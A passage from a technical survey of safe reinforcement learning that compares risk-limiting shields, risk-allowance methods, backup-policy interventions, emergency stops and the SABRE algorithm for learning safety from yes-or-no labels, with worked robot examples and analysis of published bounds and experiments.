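A δ-shield permits an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by no more than a chosen factor, which is two when δ = 0.5. The shield checks each action separately, so small risks can add up. Suppose the robot can take two optional actions in turn, each with a 0.1 risk of a fall, before a final step with an unavoidable 0.1 risk. Taking either optional action raises the risk from its lowest achievable value of 0.1 to 0.19, which the shield permits. Taking both raises it to 0.271, which exceeds a limit of 0.2.

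An optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the robot has taken in the current episode. For a deterministic policy, the total is

Σ p_k [q(s_k, a_k) − β(s_k)],

where p_k is the probability of having followed the present path as far as step k. The shield permits an action as long as the total does not exceed the limit minus β at the start. In the example, this leaves 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first optional risk uses 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. This works because there is only one path on which the robot can take both risks. At the two landings, driving on uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 whichever landing the robot is on, and the limit of 0.5 permits it. The optimistic shield therefore lets the robot fall in every episode.

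A pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the robot will take the greatest possible risk wherever the shield cannot observe it. The robot therefore has to lower this worst-case risk through safe actions before it may take a risk. With the two optional risks, the worst policy has a risk of 0.271, so the robot needs a reduction of 0.071 to meet the limit of 0.2. It has made no reduction at the start, so it cannot take the first risk. Declining that risk lowers the worst case by 0.081, which is enough to permit the second.

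A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. At the landings, one such shield lets the robot drive on with probability up to p at the left and up to 1 − p at the right. The best value achievable under this shield is 0.5 × 4p + 0.5 × 2(1 − p) = 1 + p, so the choice of p determines how much reward remains. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding one.

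| Shield | Keeps every policy within the limit? | Allows every safe policy? | Best value at the landings | Highest risk at the landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (lowest risk only) | Yes | Only if the limit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| δ-shield | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Optimistic | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated | Yes | No | 1 to 2 | 0.5 |

The δ-shield is as strict as the classical shield at the landings because the lowest achievable risk there is 0, and twice 0 is still 0.

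### Building a shield from logs

Heck and colleagues also give a practical way to approach a saturated shield. Their algorithm starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of what the learner proposed in each situation. It adds a proposal to the permitted set if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows would still meet the limit, so every intermediate shield is safe. The order of the log matters, because a risky action of little value early on can use up the allowance that a more valuable action would need later.

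The algorithm can also collect the log while the robot runs, but it may change the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, it could let the robot keep driving at the left landing in some episodes and at the right landing in others. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but the robot would fall every time.

The experiments covered a corridor with a pit, a battery management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety, with a risk limit of 0.2. Percentages are the share of proposed actions that each shield allowed. The δ-shield here is an additive version, which caps the increase in risk at an amount instead of a factor.

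| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2.0%, risk 0 | 73.5%, risk 0.125 | 96.8%, risk 0.125 |
| Battery management | 0.479 | 77.1%, risk 0 | 100%, risk 0.479 | 90.8%, risk 0.097 |
| Smaller drone task | 0.240 | 20.7%, risk 0 | 100%, risk 0.240 | 65.6%, risk 0.200 |
| Larger drone task | 0.912 | 16.0%, risk 0 | 91.5%, risk 0.139 | 74.3%, risk 0.200 |

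The classical shield blocked 98% of the corridor agent's actions, even though that agent stayed within the safety limit without a shield. With the additive δ-shield, agents exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks. In the larger drone task, the agent stayed within the limit and the additive δ-shield allowed more actions than the shield built from logs, but nobody could have relied on this in advance. In most cases, building the shield during operation worked almost as well as building it from existing logs. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

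Logs helped much less when the agent acted at random. In the smaller drone task, the shield built from logs allowed 72.2% of the random agent's actions, the same as the classical shield. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a whole history, so log entries rarely apply again. A shield that uses only the current state avoids this problem, and it allowed 81.2% in the same test. But in the larger drone task, it allowed only 16% of the reward-seeking agent's actions, while the shield with memory allowed 74.3%.

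In most cases, the share of allowed actions was close to its maximum after 40,000 construction steps, and the shields could answer at least 700 queries per second. The share of allowed actions measures permissiveness, not reward, and a shield that blocks only one action in a hundred can still greatly reduce reward if that action is the only way to reach the goal.

### Adding a risk allowance to the state

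The two landings are difficult because the shield does not know what the robot would do at the landing it did not reach. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by making the learner declare in advance how it will divide its risk. They add a number x to each state, which is the risk the robot may still take. At the start, x equals the limit λ. Whenever the robot acts, it also chooses an allowance x′(s′) for every possible next state. Its choices must satisfy two conditions:

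Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) x′(s′) ≤ x, and x′(s′) ≥ β(s′),

where the sum runs over actions and next states. The first condition means that the average allowance cannot rise. The second prevents the robot from promising a lower risk than any policy can achieve.

β is 1 in a bad state, so the allowance there must also be 1. If the average allowance starts at λ and never rises, the robot can be in a bad state with probability at most λ. Every policy that satisfies the two conditions is therefore safe, including the poor ones a learner tries early in training.

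At the landings, the robot can assign an allowance of 1 to the left landing and 0 to the right. The average is 0.5, so the robot may drive on at the left landing and earn the full reward of 2. Another learner can divide the allowance the other way, and the same shield works for both. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the action probabilities proposed along the current path.

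The method also recovers the reward gained by mixing routes at the staircase. With a limit of 0.01, the robot can choose the corridor edge and the long way with equal probability, and give them allowances of 0.02 and 0 respectively. It then earns 6.5, compared with 5 under the rule that reapplies the original limit after every step.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the enlarged problem earns exactly as much as the best safe policy in the original one, if β is exact. If the computer uses a slight overestimate of β, the loss approaches zero as the error does, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. The shield then adds nothing to the loss in reward from the safety limit, even when λ is positive. But the learner has to explore a larger problem, in which the allowance is a continuous number, so training may take longer.

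The experiments combined the shield with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The tasks were media streaming, two versions of a grid with bombs, two versions of a bridge over lava, and Pacman, with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and testing. In the four grid and bridge tasks, its return reached or almost reached 1, the reward for reaching the goal. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where the shortest route was too risky. Two standard methods for constrained problems, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, appeared to learn the safety limit but earned much less reward. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of violation counts.

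### When the learner has to estimate the risk

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the risk allowance to problems with no model of the environment. Its algorithm, ProSh, limits expected discounted cost. It trains a neural network, called a cost critic, to estimate the lowest future cost after each action. If the learner's proposed action probabilities would exceed the allowance, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost to bring the expected cost back within the allowance.

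The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error, Δ. If the starting allowance is x₀, and x₀ is large enough for the critic to consider the task feasible, the expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c),

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the excess is at most 2, so an engineer with a cost budget of 10 could start with an allowance of 8. With Δ = 0.1, the possible excess is 20, and no positive starting allowance would guarantee the budget. An untrained critic can easily have a larger error than that, so the bound offers least protection at the beginning of training.

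The paper proves that ProSh can approach the best safe reward only in deterministic environments. When outcomes are random, the learner gives each action a single allowance, and a fixed formula distributes it among the possible next states. Both landings would receive 0.5, so the robot could drive on half the time at each and earn 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 instead of 2.

Experiments on six simulated robot tasks compared ProSh with five other algorithms, using three random seeds each. In the two tasks that limited speed, ProSh stayed within its cost budget of 10 throughout training. PPO-Saute was also safe and earned more reward in one of them. In the two tasks that required driving in a circle, ProSh met the budget only after a few steps of training. It earned more reward there than PPO-Saute, which was again the only other safe method. In the two tasks that required reaching a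 goal past hazards, ProSh's average cost was below the budget of 5, but the variation between runs extended above it. CPO and FOCOPS earned more reward in these tasks but broke the budget, while PPO-Saute stayed safe but earned almost no reward.

### Shields for uncertain transition probabilities

An engineer who can sample each action many times can build a shield with stronger guarantees. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calculates a confidence interval for every transition probability, then computes β and checks the allowances using the worst probabilities inside these intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield meets the real risk limit.

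This is difficult when accidents are rare. Suppose a model has 20 states and 4 actions, and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all 1,600 possible transitions together. If an action never leads to a fall in 1,000 trials, the engineer must still allow for a fall probability as high as about 0.011. Over ten such steps, the worst-case risk of a fall is about 0.10. More trials reduce this risk, but never to zero. The engineer can rule out a transition only by knowing in advance which transitions are possible, or by assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

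The paper also bounds the reward lost when β is not exact. Let e be the largest error in β for the worst-case model, and let m be the risk limit minus the calculated β at the start. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most

2B × e/(e + m).

The fraction is the share of episodes in which the robot would have to follow a more cautious policy to make up for the error. With a limit of 0.05 and a calculated β of 0.01 at the start, m is 0.04. If e = 0.001 and B = 10, the loss is at most about 0.49. If e = 0.04, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out at the staircase because the highest possible reward there is also 10.

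This compares the shielded learner with the best policy that is safe for every model within the intervals. Comparing it with the best safe policy in the real environment adds a second fraction, ηT/(κ + ηT), where η measures the largest difference between the true probabilities and those in the intervals. T is a bound on the expected number of steps until the robot either breaks the rule or can no longer break it, and κ is the margin by which some policy stays below the risk limit in the worst case. With η = 0.001, T = 10 and κ = 0.04, the additional loss is at most 4. Reducing η to 0.0001 lowers this limit to about 0.49, but usually takes around 100 times as many samples. For tasks without a short time limit, the general bound on T grows exponentially with the number of states, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful.

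If the safety model leaves out details, both optimality results also require each sequence of observations in the simplified model to correspond to only one sequence of real states. Otherwise, a safe policy might depend on details that the shield cannot observe.

In experiments with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state, the robust shields met their safety thresholds. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact earned high rewards but often missed the thresholds when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields earned less with few samples, and approached the reward available with a known model as the number of samples increased. For one version of Pacman, the researchers could not build a robust shield when they had too few samples. Each safety estimate used 15 test episodes, enough to reveal a badly failing shield but far too few to confirm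 a risk limit of 0.01.

### When a backup policy takes over

Another type of shield compares each proposed action with a backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* presents an algorithm called SAILR, which intervenes if the proposed action's estimated risk of failure exceeds the backup policy's by more than η. The backup policy then takes over, and the learner's modified task ends with a penalty of 1. Because the rule measures added risk, it does not block every action when the learner is already in a situation that the backup policy cannot make safe.

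The loss bound given earlier for a comparison policy π*, 2P(π*)/(1 − γ) + ε, follows in three steps. First, the modified task never gives a policy a higher value than the original task does. Second, it lowers the value of π* by at most [1 + 1/(1 − γ)] P(π*), where the 1 is the penalty and 1/(1 − γ) is the most reward that π* could lose after an intervention. Third, the learner's policy is within ε of the best on the modified task. Together, these steps give

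V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [1 + 1/(1 − γ)] P(π*) + ε.

With γ = 0.9 and P(π*) = 0.05, this bound is 0.55 + ε. The simpler earlier bound is 1 + ε because it uses a factor of 20 instead of 11.

These figures are correct only if P(π*) is normalised properly. P(π*) is the average of γᵗ, where t is the number of steps before the first intervention and γᵗ is taken as 0 if none occurs, so it lies between 0 and 1. The paper's equivalent formula takes the discounted sum of the probabilities that an intervention has occurred by each step, and multiplies it by 1 − γ. Leaving out the factor 1 − γ gives a P(π*) of 0.5 instead of 0.05, and a bound of 10 instead of 1.

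The simpler bound is uninformative whenever P(π*) is at least 0.5, whatever the value of γ. With γ = 0.9, this happens if π* always triggers an intervention within its first seven steps. The tighter version remains informative until P(π*) reaches about 0.91. The actual loss may be smaller than either bound, since the learner may find another policy that earns as much as π*.

SAILR removes the backup mechanism after training, so the returned policy has to be safe by itself. If the risk estimates are sound, the policy's discounted probability of failure is at most the estimate for the backup policy plus η/(1 − γ) + ε. The ε term is a serious weakness because an error of 0.1, which is only 1% of the reward scale when γ = 0.9, allows the probability of failure to rise by 0.1. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduces that increase to 0.01, but it also raises the factor in the reward bound from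 11 to 20, so a P(π*) of 0.05 allows a loss of 1 instead of 0.55. During training, while the backup mechanism is active, the safety bound does not include ε.

The paper also identifies the least restrictive rule among those that achieve the lowest possible risk from the start. This rule uses the lowest achievable risk as its estimate and sets η to 0, so it is a discounted version of the classical shield. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard constrained methods and still learned policies with competitive rewards.

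### Stopping the episode early

Blocking part of the environment can also make learning faster. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studies emergency stops that end an episode, with no further reward, when the robot leaves a chosen set of states. A person can trigger the stop, or a program can choose the set from recordings of an expert.

If the expert never visits the removed states, the best remaining policy earns at least as much as the expert. Otherwise, its loss against the expert is at most

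H × Σ h(s),

where the sum runs over the removed states and h(s) is the probability that the expert visits s at least once in an episode. If H = 10 and the probabilities add up to 0.05, the loss is at most 0.5. The actual loss is often smaller, because a sensible expert rarely visits states that lead to high reward only by accident.

In return, the learner has fewer states to explore. The paper quotes a regret bound for ordinary learning of order √(H|S||A|T) + H²|S|²|A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the total number of steps. Reducing 1,000 states to 100 makes the first term about three times smaller and the second 100 times smaller. In FrozenLake, a slippery grid game, emergency stops helped several algorithms learn much faster with only a small loss in final reward.

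The guarantee for sets learned from recordings is much weaker than this performance suggests. With 100 states, the theorem requires about 15 million recorded episodes to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that errors in the estimated visit probabilities add no more than 0.05 to their sum. However, Ainsworth and colleagues found that performance was fairly robust to the number of recordings.

The loss measured against the expert can also be small even when the restriction gives up a lot of reward. If the expert always takes the long way, this loss is zero when the corridor edge is removed. With a risk limit of 0.02, however, the best safe policy takes the corridor edge and earns 3 more than the expert. Stopping the robot doesn't guarantee safety either, because the stop happens only after the robot has left the chosen set. If the first state outside the set is the bottom of the stairs, the robot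 has already fallen when the button is pressed.

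## Learning which policies are safe from yes-or-no labels

Building a shield requires first specifying which states are bad, and the owner of a cleaning robot may be unable to do that. The robot sees camera images, and no simple formula identifies the ones that show an electrical cord. But the owner can look at an image and say whether driving forwards there would be safe. Bennett and colleagues developed SABRE ("SAfe Binary-feedback REinforcement learning"), which learns from such yes-or-no answers and runs only policies that the answers so far prove safe.

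A person answers the robot's questions between episodes, so nobody has to supervise the robot in real time. The robot can ask only about states it has already seen, because nobody can list every possible camera image in advance. But it can ask about actions it hasn't taken, so it can learn that driving off the landing is unsafe without falling.

### What a set of labels proves

SABRE starts with a class F of candidate safety functions. Each candidate marks every action in every state as safe or unsafe, and the method assumes that one of them, f*, is always right.

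Suppose the robot faces the stairs and each step forwards moves it 10 cm closer. Staying put is always safe. Driving forwards is safe if the robot is at least t cm from the edge and unsafe otherwise, but the robot does not know t, so F contains one candidate for every t from 0 to 100. The data D contain two labels for driving forwards, "safe" at 70 cm and "unsafe" at 20 cm.

| Set | Definition | In the example |
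|---|---|---|
| Version space V(D) | Candidates in F that agree with every label in D | Thresholds above 20 cm, up to and including 70 cm |
| Region of disagreement RDᵃ(D) | States where candidates in V(D) disagree about action a | Distances between 20 and 70 cm |
| Certified class Π(D) | Policies in Π that every candidate in V(D) counts as safe, plus π_safe | Policies that drive forwards only at 70 cm or more |

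If the true threshold is 30 cm, driving forwards at 30, 40, 50 or 60 cm is safe too, but the two labels do not prove it. Any reward the robot gives up for this reason is part of the certification cost.

Bennett and colleagues use a linear safety function to show that numeric safety measurements can leave a much smaller region of disagreement than yes-or-no labels. The extra detail does not always help in practice. In a test in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a filter learned to select safe recordings from 200 labelled ones. The labels gave either the exact cost of each recording or only whether it exceeded the budget. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, 19.0% of the recordings selected with yes-or-no labels were unsafe, compared with 23.8% with numeric labels. A policy that imitated the selected recordings had a cost of 6.6 with yes-or-no labels and 31.0 with numeric ones, against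 a budget of 20. The test used only three random seeds, and safety in these tasks was easy to recognise from the state.

### The reward lost to uncertainty

Let U(D) be the largest probability, over all policies in Π_safe, that an episode meets at least one state where the safety of some action is unknown. Bennett and colleagues prove that every policy π̂ in Π(D) satisfies

SubOpt(π̂; Π_safe) ≤ SubOpt(π̂; Π(D)) + H × U(D).

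The proof constructs a certified policy, π̃, that is nearly as good as the best safe policy, π*. π̃ acts like π* in every state where the safety of all actions is known, and like the known safe policy π_safe everywhere else. It therefore takes only actions known to be safe, so it belongs to Π(D).

Until an episode reaches an uncertain state, π̃ and π* behave identically, so both have the same probability of reaching one, which is at most U(D). In episodes that do, π̃ can earn at most H less than π*, because each of the H steps earns between 0 and 1. On average, therefore, π̃ earns at most H × U(D) less than π*. The best policy in Π(D) earns at least as much as π̃, so the same bound applies to it. Adding the learning error to this bound gives the inequality.

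With H = 5 and U(D) = 0.02, the best certified policy earns at most 0.1 less reward than the best safe policy. If the learner comes within 0.05 of the best certified policy, it earns at most 0.15 less than the best safe policy.

The proof requires π̃ to be in Π, which is not true of every class. Suppose Π contains only the four fixed routes past the staircase, and in 2% of episodes the long way meets a cord that nobody has labelled. The bound is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, but the certification cost is 5, because the long way is not certified and only staying put remains in Π(D). The policy that follows the long way until it sees a cord and then stops is not one of the four routes. The bound holds if the designer adds it to Π. Every candidate in F must also accept the actions of π_safe, which the designer can ensure by discarding the candidates that do not.

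The bound can also be much too high. U(D) counts a state as uncertain even if the only unlabelled action there is one that no good policy would take. Suppose the long way passes the top of the stairs in every episode, and nobody has labelled the action of turning on the spot there. Then U(D) is 1 and the bound is H, even though the long way may be fully certified and the certification cost may be zero.

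### Looking for uncertain states on purpose

The inequality suggests a simple method. The robot pursues reward using certified actions, switches to π_safe when it meets an uncertain state, and asks about that state after the episode. Bennett and colleagues explain that this greedy approach is hard to analyse because the robot does nothing deliberate to reduce U(D) and its policy keeps changing. The usual theory of learning from labels therefore cannot be used to bound the number of questions.

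For example, suppose a clean hallway leads to a door with a raised threshold, and a large dirty room is behind the door. The robot is not yet certified to cross the threshold. It earns no reward in the hallway, so a reward-seeking robot stays in the kitchen and may take a long time to reach the door and ask about the threshold.

SABRE separates the search for labels from the search for reward. It has two loops, one inside the other.

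The outer loop runs for N epochs. At the start of each epoch, SABRE computes the class Π(D) from the labels collected so far and keeps it fixed until the epoch ends.

The inner loop repeats the following steps B times within each epoch:

1. Replace the real reward with a reward of 1 for every step in a state where the safety of some action is unknown.
2. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy in the fixed class that earns nearly the highest such reward.
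3. Run this policy for m episodes.
4. Ask for a label for every uncertain action in the states the robot saw, and add the answers to D.

After the last epoch, the algorithm returns to the real reward and searches the final certified class.

In the threshold example, suppose every episode starts at 70 cm. In the first epoch, the robot may drive forwards once, to 60 cm, where staying put is the only action certified as safe. The owner confirms that driving forwards is safe at 60 cm, so in the next epoch the robot can reach 50 cm. After four epochs, it has labels for 60, 50, 40 and 30 cm. The candidates still disagree about distances between 20 and 30 cm, but the robot moves in steps of 10 cm and never stops there, so U(D) is zero.

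The theorem uses N = H epochs because each epoch extends what the robot has learned by one step, and an episode has only H steps. Bennett and colleagues suspect that updating the certified class more often, in a single loop, might also work, but they have no proof.

A filter can keep the ordinary learning algorithm within the certified class by replacing every uncertified action with the action π_safe would take. It works like a shield that becomes less strict as labels arrive. If F consists of linear classifiers, two linear programmes can check an action by finding the lowest and highest safety scores that any candidate in V(D) gives it. The action is certified if the lowest score is at least zero, and unsafe if the highest is negative. Otherwise, the robot needs to ask for a label.

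### How many episodes and labels SABRE needs

The main theorem guarantees that SubOpt(π̂; Π_safe) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the labels are correct, f* belongs to F and π_safe is safe, then the returned policy and every policy the robot runs during learning are certain to be safe, whatever the value of δ. Half of ε covers the reward lost to certification and half covers the learning error, so with H = 5 and ε = 0.1, SABRE has to reduce U(D) to 0.01.

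The ordinary learning algorithm must be able to optimise any reward over any certified class. Write n(ε, δ) for the number of episodes it needs. The theorem also depends on three measures of difficulty:

- d_Π, the policy-cover dimension, is the number of policies needed to visit every set of states, in total, at least as often as any single policy does. In a small environment, it is at most the number of states, because one policy per state is enough.
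- d_VC is the VC dimension of F, which is 1 in the threshold example.
- d_θ is a bound on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how widely nearly correct candidates disagree.

The disagreement coefficient depends on the candidates that differ from the truth in at most a fraction r of the states a policy visits. It is the fraction of states where at least two of these candidates disagree, divided by r, at the value of r that makes this ratio largest. If the robot visits all distances equally often, thresholds within r of the truth disagree over a range of width 2r, so the coefficient is 2.

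The coefficient can be much larger if a label reveals little about other states. Suppose the robot visits each of a floor's 1,000 tiles equally often, and at most one tile is loose. If none is loose, every candidate that marks a tile as loose is wrong about only 0.1% of the floor, but together these candidates disagree about all of it. The coefficient is 1,000, and the robot has to ask about every tile.

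Leaving out constants and most logarithms, SABRE needs at most on the order of

H⁴ d_Π d_θ² d_VC/ε + H d_Π × n(ε/H², δ)

episodes and, with A actions,

A H² d_Π d_θ² d_VC × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ)

labels. The second term in the episode count is usually the larger one. SABRE calls the ordinary learning algorithm about H × d_Π times, and each call has to be accurate to about ε/H².

SABRE's bound on the number of labels grows slowly as the required accuracy increases. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) gives the usual bound for labelled examples that arrive at random as roughly proportional to 1/ε, so the same reduction would take about ten times as many labels. SABRE's bound is useful mainly when there are very many possible states. For a robot with 20 states, 4 actions and H = 10, with d_θ = 2, d_VC = 1, ε = 0.1 and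 δ = 0.05, it gives more than 200,000 labels, but the robot has only 80 state-action pairs and its owner could label them all.

As noted earlier, the goal is stated for Π, but the theorem is about Π_safe. Both the October 2022 preprint and the version published in 2023 have this mismatch.

### What the ratio of two bounds shows

Bennett and colleagues apply the theorem to three kinds of environment, each with a different learning algorithm. The table shows the published bounds without logarithms and without the factor d_θ² d_VC, which appears in every bound for SABRE.

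| Environment | Learning algorithm | Episodes for the algorithm alone | Episodes for SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| S states | UCB-VI | H³SA/ε² | H⁸S²A/ε² |
| Block MDP with S hidden situations | HOMER | H⁴S⁸A⁴/ε² | H⁹S⁹A⁴/ε² |
| Transitions through one of d hidden outcomes | Rep-UCB | H⁵d⁴A²/ε² | H¹⁰d⁵A²/ε² |

In the preprint, Bennett and colleagues gave higher figures for the first row, H³S³A/ε² and H⁸S⁴A/ε². They rely on a regret bound that holds only after about S³A episodes, so the preprint raised the power of S to cover that condition. The published version uses the lower figures, which are valid once the number of episodes is large enough.

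In both versions, SABRE's bound in the first row is H⁵S times the bound for UCB-VI alone, because SABRE calls the learning algorithm about H × S times and each call has to be H² times as accurate, which takes H⁴ times as many episodes. For the robot with 20 states and 4 actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is 80,000 episodes for UCB-VI alone and 160 billion for SABRE, or 2 million times as many. The factor d_θ² d_VC need not multiply this ratio, because in the theorem it applies only to the smaller term.

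The factor of 2 million is a ratio of two upper bounds, so learning safely may not take that much longer. The ratio limits how much more data SABRE can need in the worst case. UCB-VI's worst-case bound is close to the best possible, so most of the slack is probably in the analysis of SABRE, but Bennett and colleagues give no lower bound for learning safety from labels. The ratio does not measure lost reward, because each algorithm ends within ε of the best policy in its own comparison class.

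### What the experiment tests

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small Block MDP with 4 actions, a horizon of H = 5 and 21 hidden states. In each episode, the agent could follow or switch between four paths. One path gave the highest possible return, 2.8, but revealed little about safety at each step. Another gave a reward of −1 per step but revealed safety information faster. The safe action led to a path with no reward, and unsafe actions led to a path that also gave −1 per step.

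The learning algorithm was PPO, which works well in practice but lacks the guarantee the theorem requires. The agent spent 5,500 episodes exploring safety, 1,000 learning to earn reward and 500 running the resulting policy. The researchers repeated the experiment five times.

SABRE took no unsafe action in any run and finished near the optimal return of 2.8. PPO without safety restrictions reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions while learning. SABRE queried labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Seven thousand five-step episodes contain 35,000 pairs, so this is about 70 labels if the percentage counts only the actions taken.

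The path worth 2.8 was itself safe, so requiring safety lost no reward by design, and the penalty on the unsafe path discouraged even the unrestricted learner from taking it. The similar returns therefore do not show that safe policies generally earn almost as much as unsafe ones. At the staircase, the shortcut earns twice as much as the long way. The experiment did show that SABRE could make the loss from certification and the learning error small.

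The experiment does not test the theorem's episode counts either. With H = 5, d_Π = 21, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof require 2,184 iterations per epoch and more than 30 million episodes per batch, but the researchers used one iteration per epoch and batches of 100 episodes. Rewards also ran from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, so the bound on the certification cost would have to be three times as large, or 0.3 for U(D) = 0.02.

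The published version adds a comparison with the greedy method, which also took only certified actions. With two epochs and batches of 100 episodes, SABRE reached a return of 1.9, about two thirds of the optimum, using around 70 labels, the fewest in the comparison. But Bennett and colleagues describe the greedy method as almost as competitive overall, even though they designed the environment to favour exploring safety first. PPO tries many actions while it learns, so the greedy method may have reached enough uncertain states without targeting them. It is an open question whether the greedy method has a guarantee of its own or fails badly in some environments.

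### If the true safety rule is not among the candidates

Bennett and colleagues call the assumption that F contains the true safety function a major limitation. Suppose an electrical cord crosses the floor 90 cm from the stairs, so driving forwards is unsafe there but safe at 70 cm. If F contains only rules that call driving forwards safe beyond some threshold distance from the stairs, no function in F fits both facts.

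The order of the questions determines whether the error leads to an unsafe action or a loss of reward. If the robot asks about 70 cm first, the answer "safe" rules out every threshold above 70 cm. Every remaining threshold classifies driving forwards at 90 cm as safe, so the robot drives over the cord without asking. If it asks about 90 cm first, the answer "unsafe" leaves only thresholds above 90 cm, and the robot gives up all the safe floor closer to the stairs.

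The robot may never detect the mistake. It asks only where candidates disagree, so either answer fits at least one remaining candidate. If it updates the version space after every answer, as the software in the experiment does, the labels can never contradict F. If it asks in batches, it may receive the labels for 70 and 90 cm together, which rule out every candidate. The formal definition then certifies every policy, because no candidate remains that classifies any policy as unsafe. Software should treat an empty version space as an error and return to π_safe.

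The owner can check the robot's certifications by labeling a random sample of the actions it has certified as safe. If the owner checks 300 and finds none unsafe, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of all the certified actions are unsafe. This is much weaker than SABRE's guarantee, but it does not depend on F.

A larger class F is more likely to contain the truth but makes certification harder. With classifiers based on a Gaussian kernel, every possible set of labels has some candidate that fits it. A label then proves nothing about any other state, so every unlabelled point stays in the region of disagreement. Bennett and colleagues suggest assuming a minimum gap between the scores of safe and unsafe actions, but this assumption may also be wrong. For neural networks, they suggest estimating uncertainty from the disagreement among several trained models, but warn that the safety guarantee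 may then no longer hold.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes EPO-Safe, a method in which a language model uses a yes-or-no danger signal to form safety rules in ordinary language. The method does not fix a mathematical class of candidates. In all five text scenarios, both models tested achieved perfect safety by the second round. This experimental result does not rule out unsafe actions in the first round or prove that the rules will hold elsewhere.

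### If there is no known safe policy

Without π_safe, SABRE may not be able to start unless someone supplies enough labels in advance. The proof about certification cost also requires a safe action for every uncertain state the robot may reach.

π_safe can be a policy that hands control to an expert, but the expert then has to be available during the episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies learning with such requests for help in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

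Another option is to accept unsafe actions during training. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, 2024) let the robot run its current policy and learn from labels afterwards. They also need fewer labels because they ask about segments of an episode instead of single actions. The evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. With five-step segments, a ten-step episode needs two labels instead of ten. They ask only about episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states, so they ask less often as training continues.

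Every step in a segment receives the segment's label, and the method counts a state-action pair as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A truly unsafe pair appears only in unsafe segments, so the method never mistakes it for a safe one, provided that the labels are correct and cover every pair. But the method may count a safe pair as unsafe. If a safe patch of floor near the stairs appears in ten segments, and six of them also contain an unsafe step, the robot learns to avoid the patch. A policy that meets the cost limit under the learned labels therefore also meets the real limit, but it may give up reward unnecessarily. Labelling single steps removes this error but requires asking more questions.

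In simulated robot and driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues report results close to those of a learner that knows the true costs. Their guarantee applies to policies judged with the learned costs, not to the episodes the robot runs before it has learned those costs.

### If some labels are wrong

SABRE discards every candidate that disagrees with a label, so one wrong answer can eliminate the correct candidate. Suppose the true threshold is 30 cm. If the owner wrongly answers "safe" at 25 cm, SABRE certifies the robot to drive forwards at that distance. If the owner wrongly answers "unsafe" at 50 cm, the robot never drives forwards at 30, 40 or 50 cm and never asks about those distances again.

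If a careful owner has a 5% chance of getting each label wrong, the chance of at least one error in 70 labels is about 97%. Taking the majority answer of three people for each label reduces this to about 40%. Using seven people reduces it to about 1.3% but requires 490 answers. These figures assume that people make errors independently. Adding more people doesn't help if a dark image hides the stairs from all of them.

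*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows for random errors in the labels. It studies systems that learn from human judgements, such as language models, and sets limits on average harmlessness rather than a rule for each action. The chance that an evaluator judges a response acceptable rises with the response's safety margin, along a curve that the method assumes is known. With the usual logistic curve, a response exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of approval and one with a margin of 0.2 has about 55%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes around 400 answers.

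The method, ZO-LBPG, also needs a starting policy that meets every limit with room to spare. It guarantees with high probability that every policy it runs is safe, including the slightly altered policies it tries only to learn how to improve. SABRE guarantees safety with certainty if its assumptions hold. ZO-LBPG needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ episodes and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human answers, where d is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy and logarithmic factors are left out. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term for human answers by 100 million, while SABRE's label bound doubles. Noise only partly explains this difference, because the methods also differ in their safety requirements and the kinds of policy they use.

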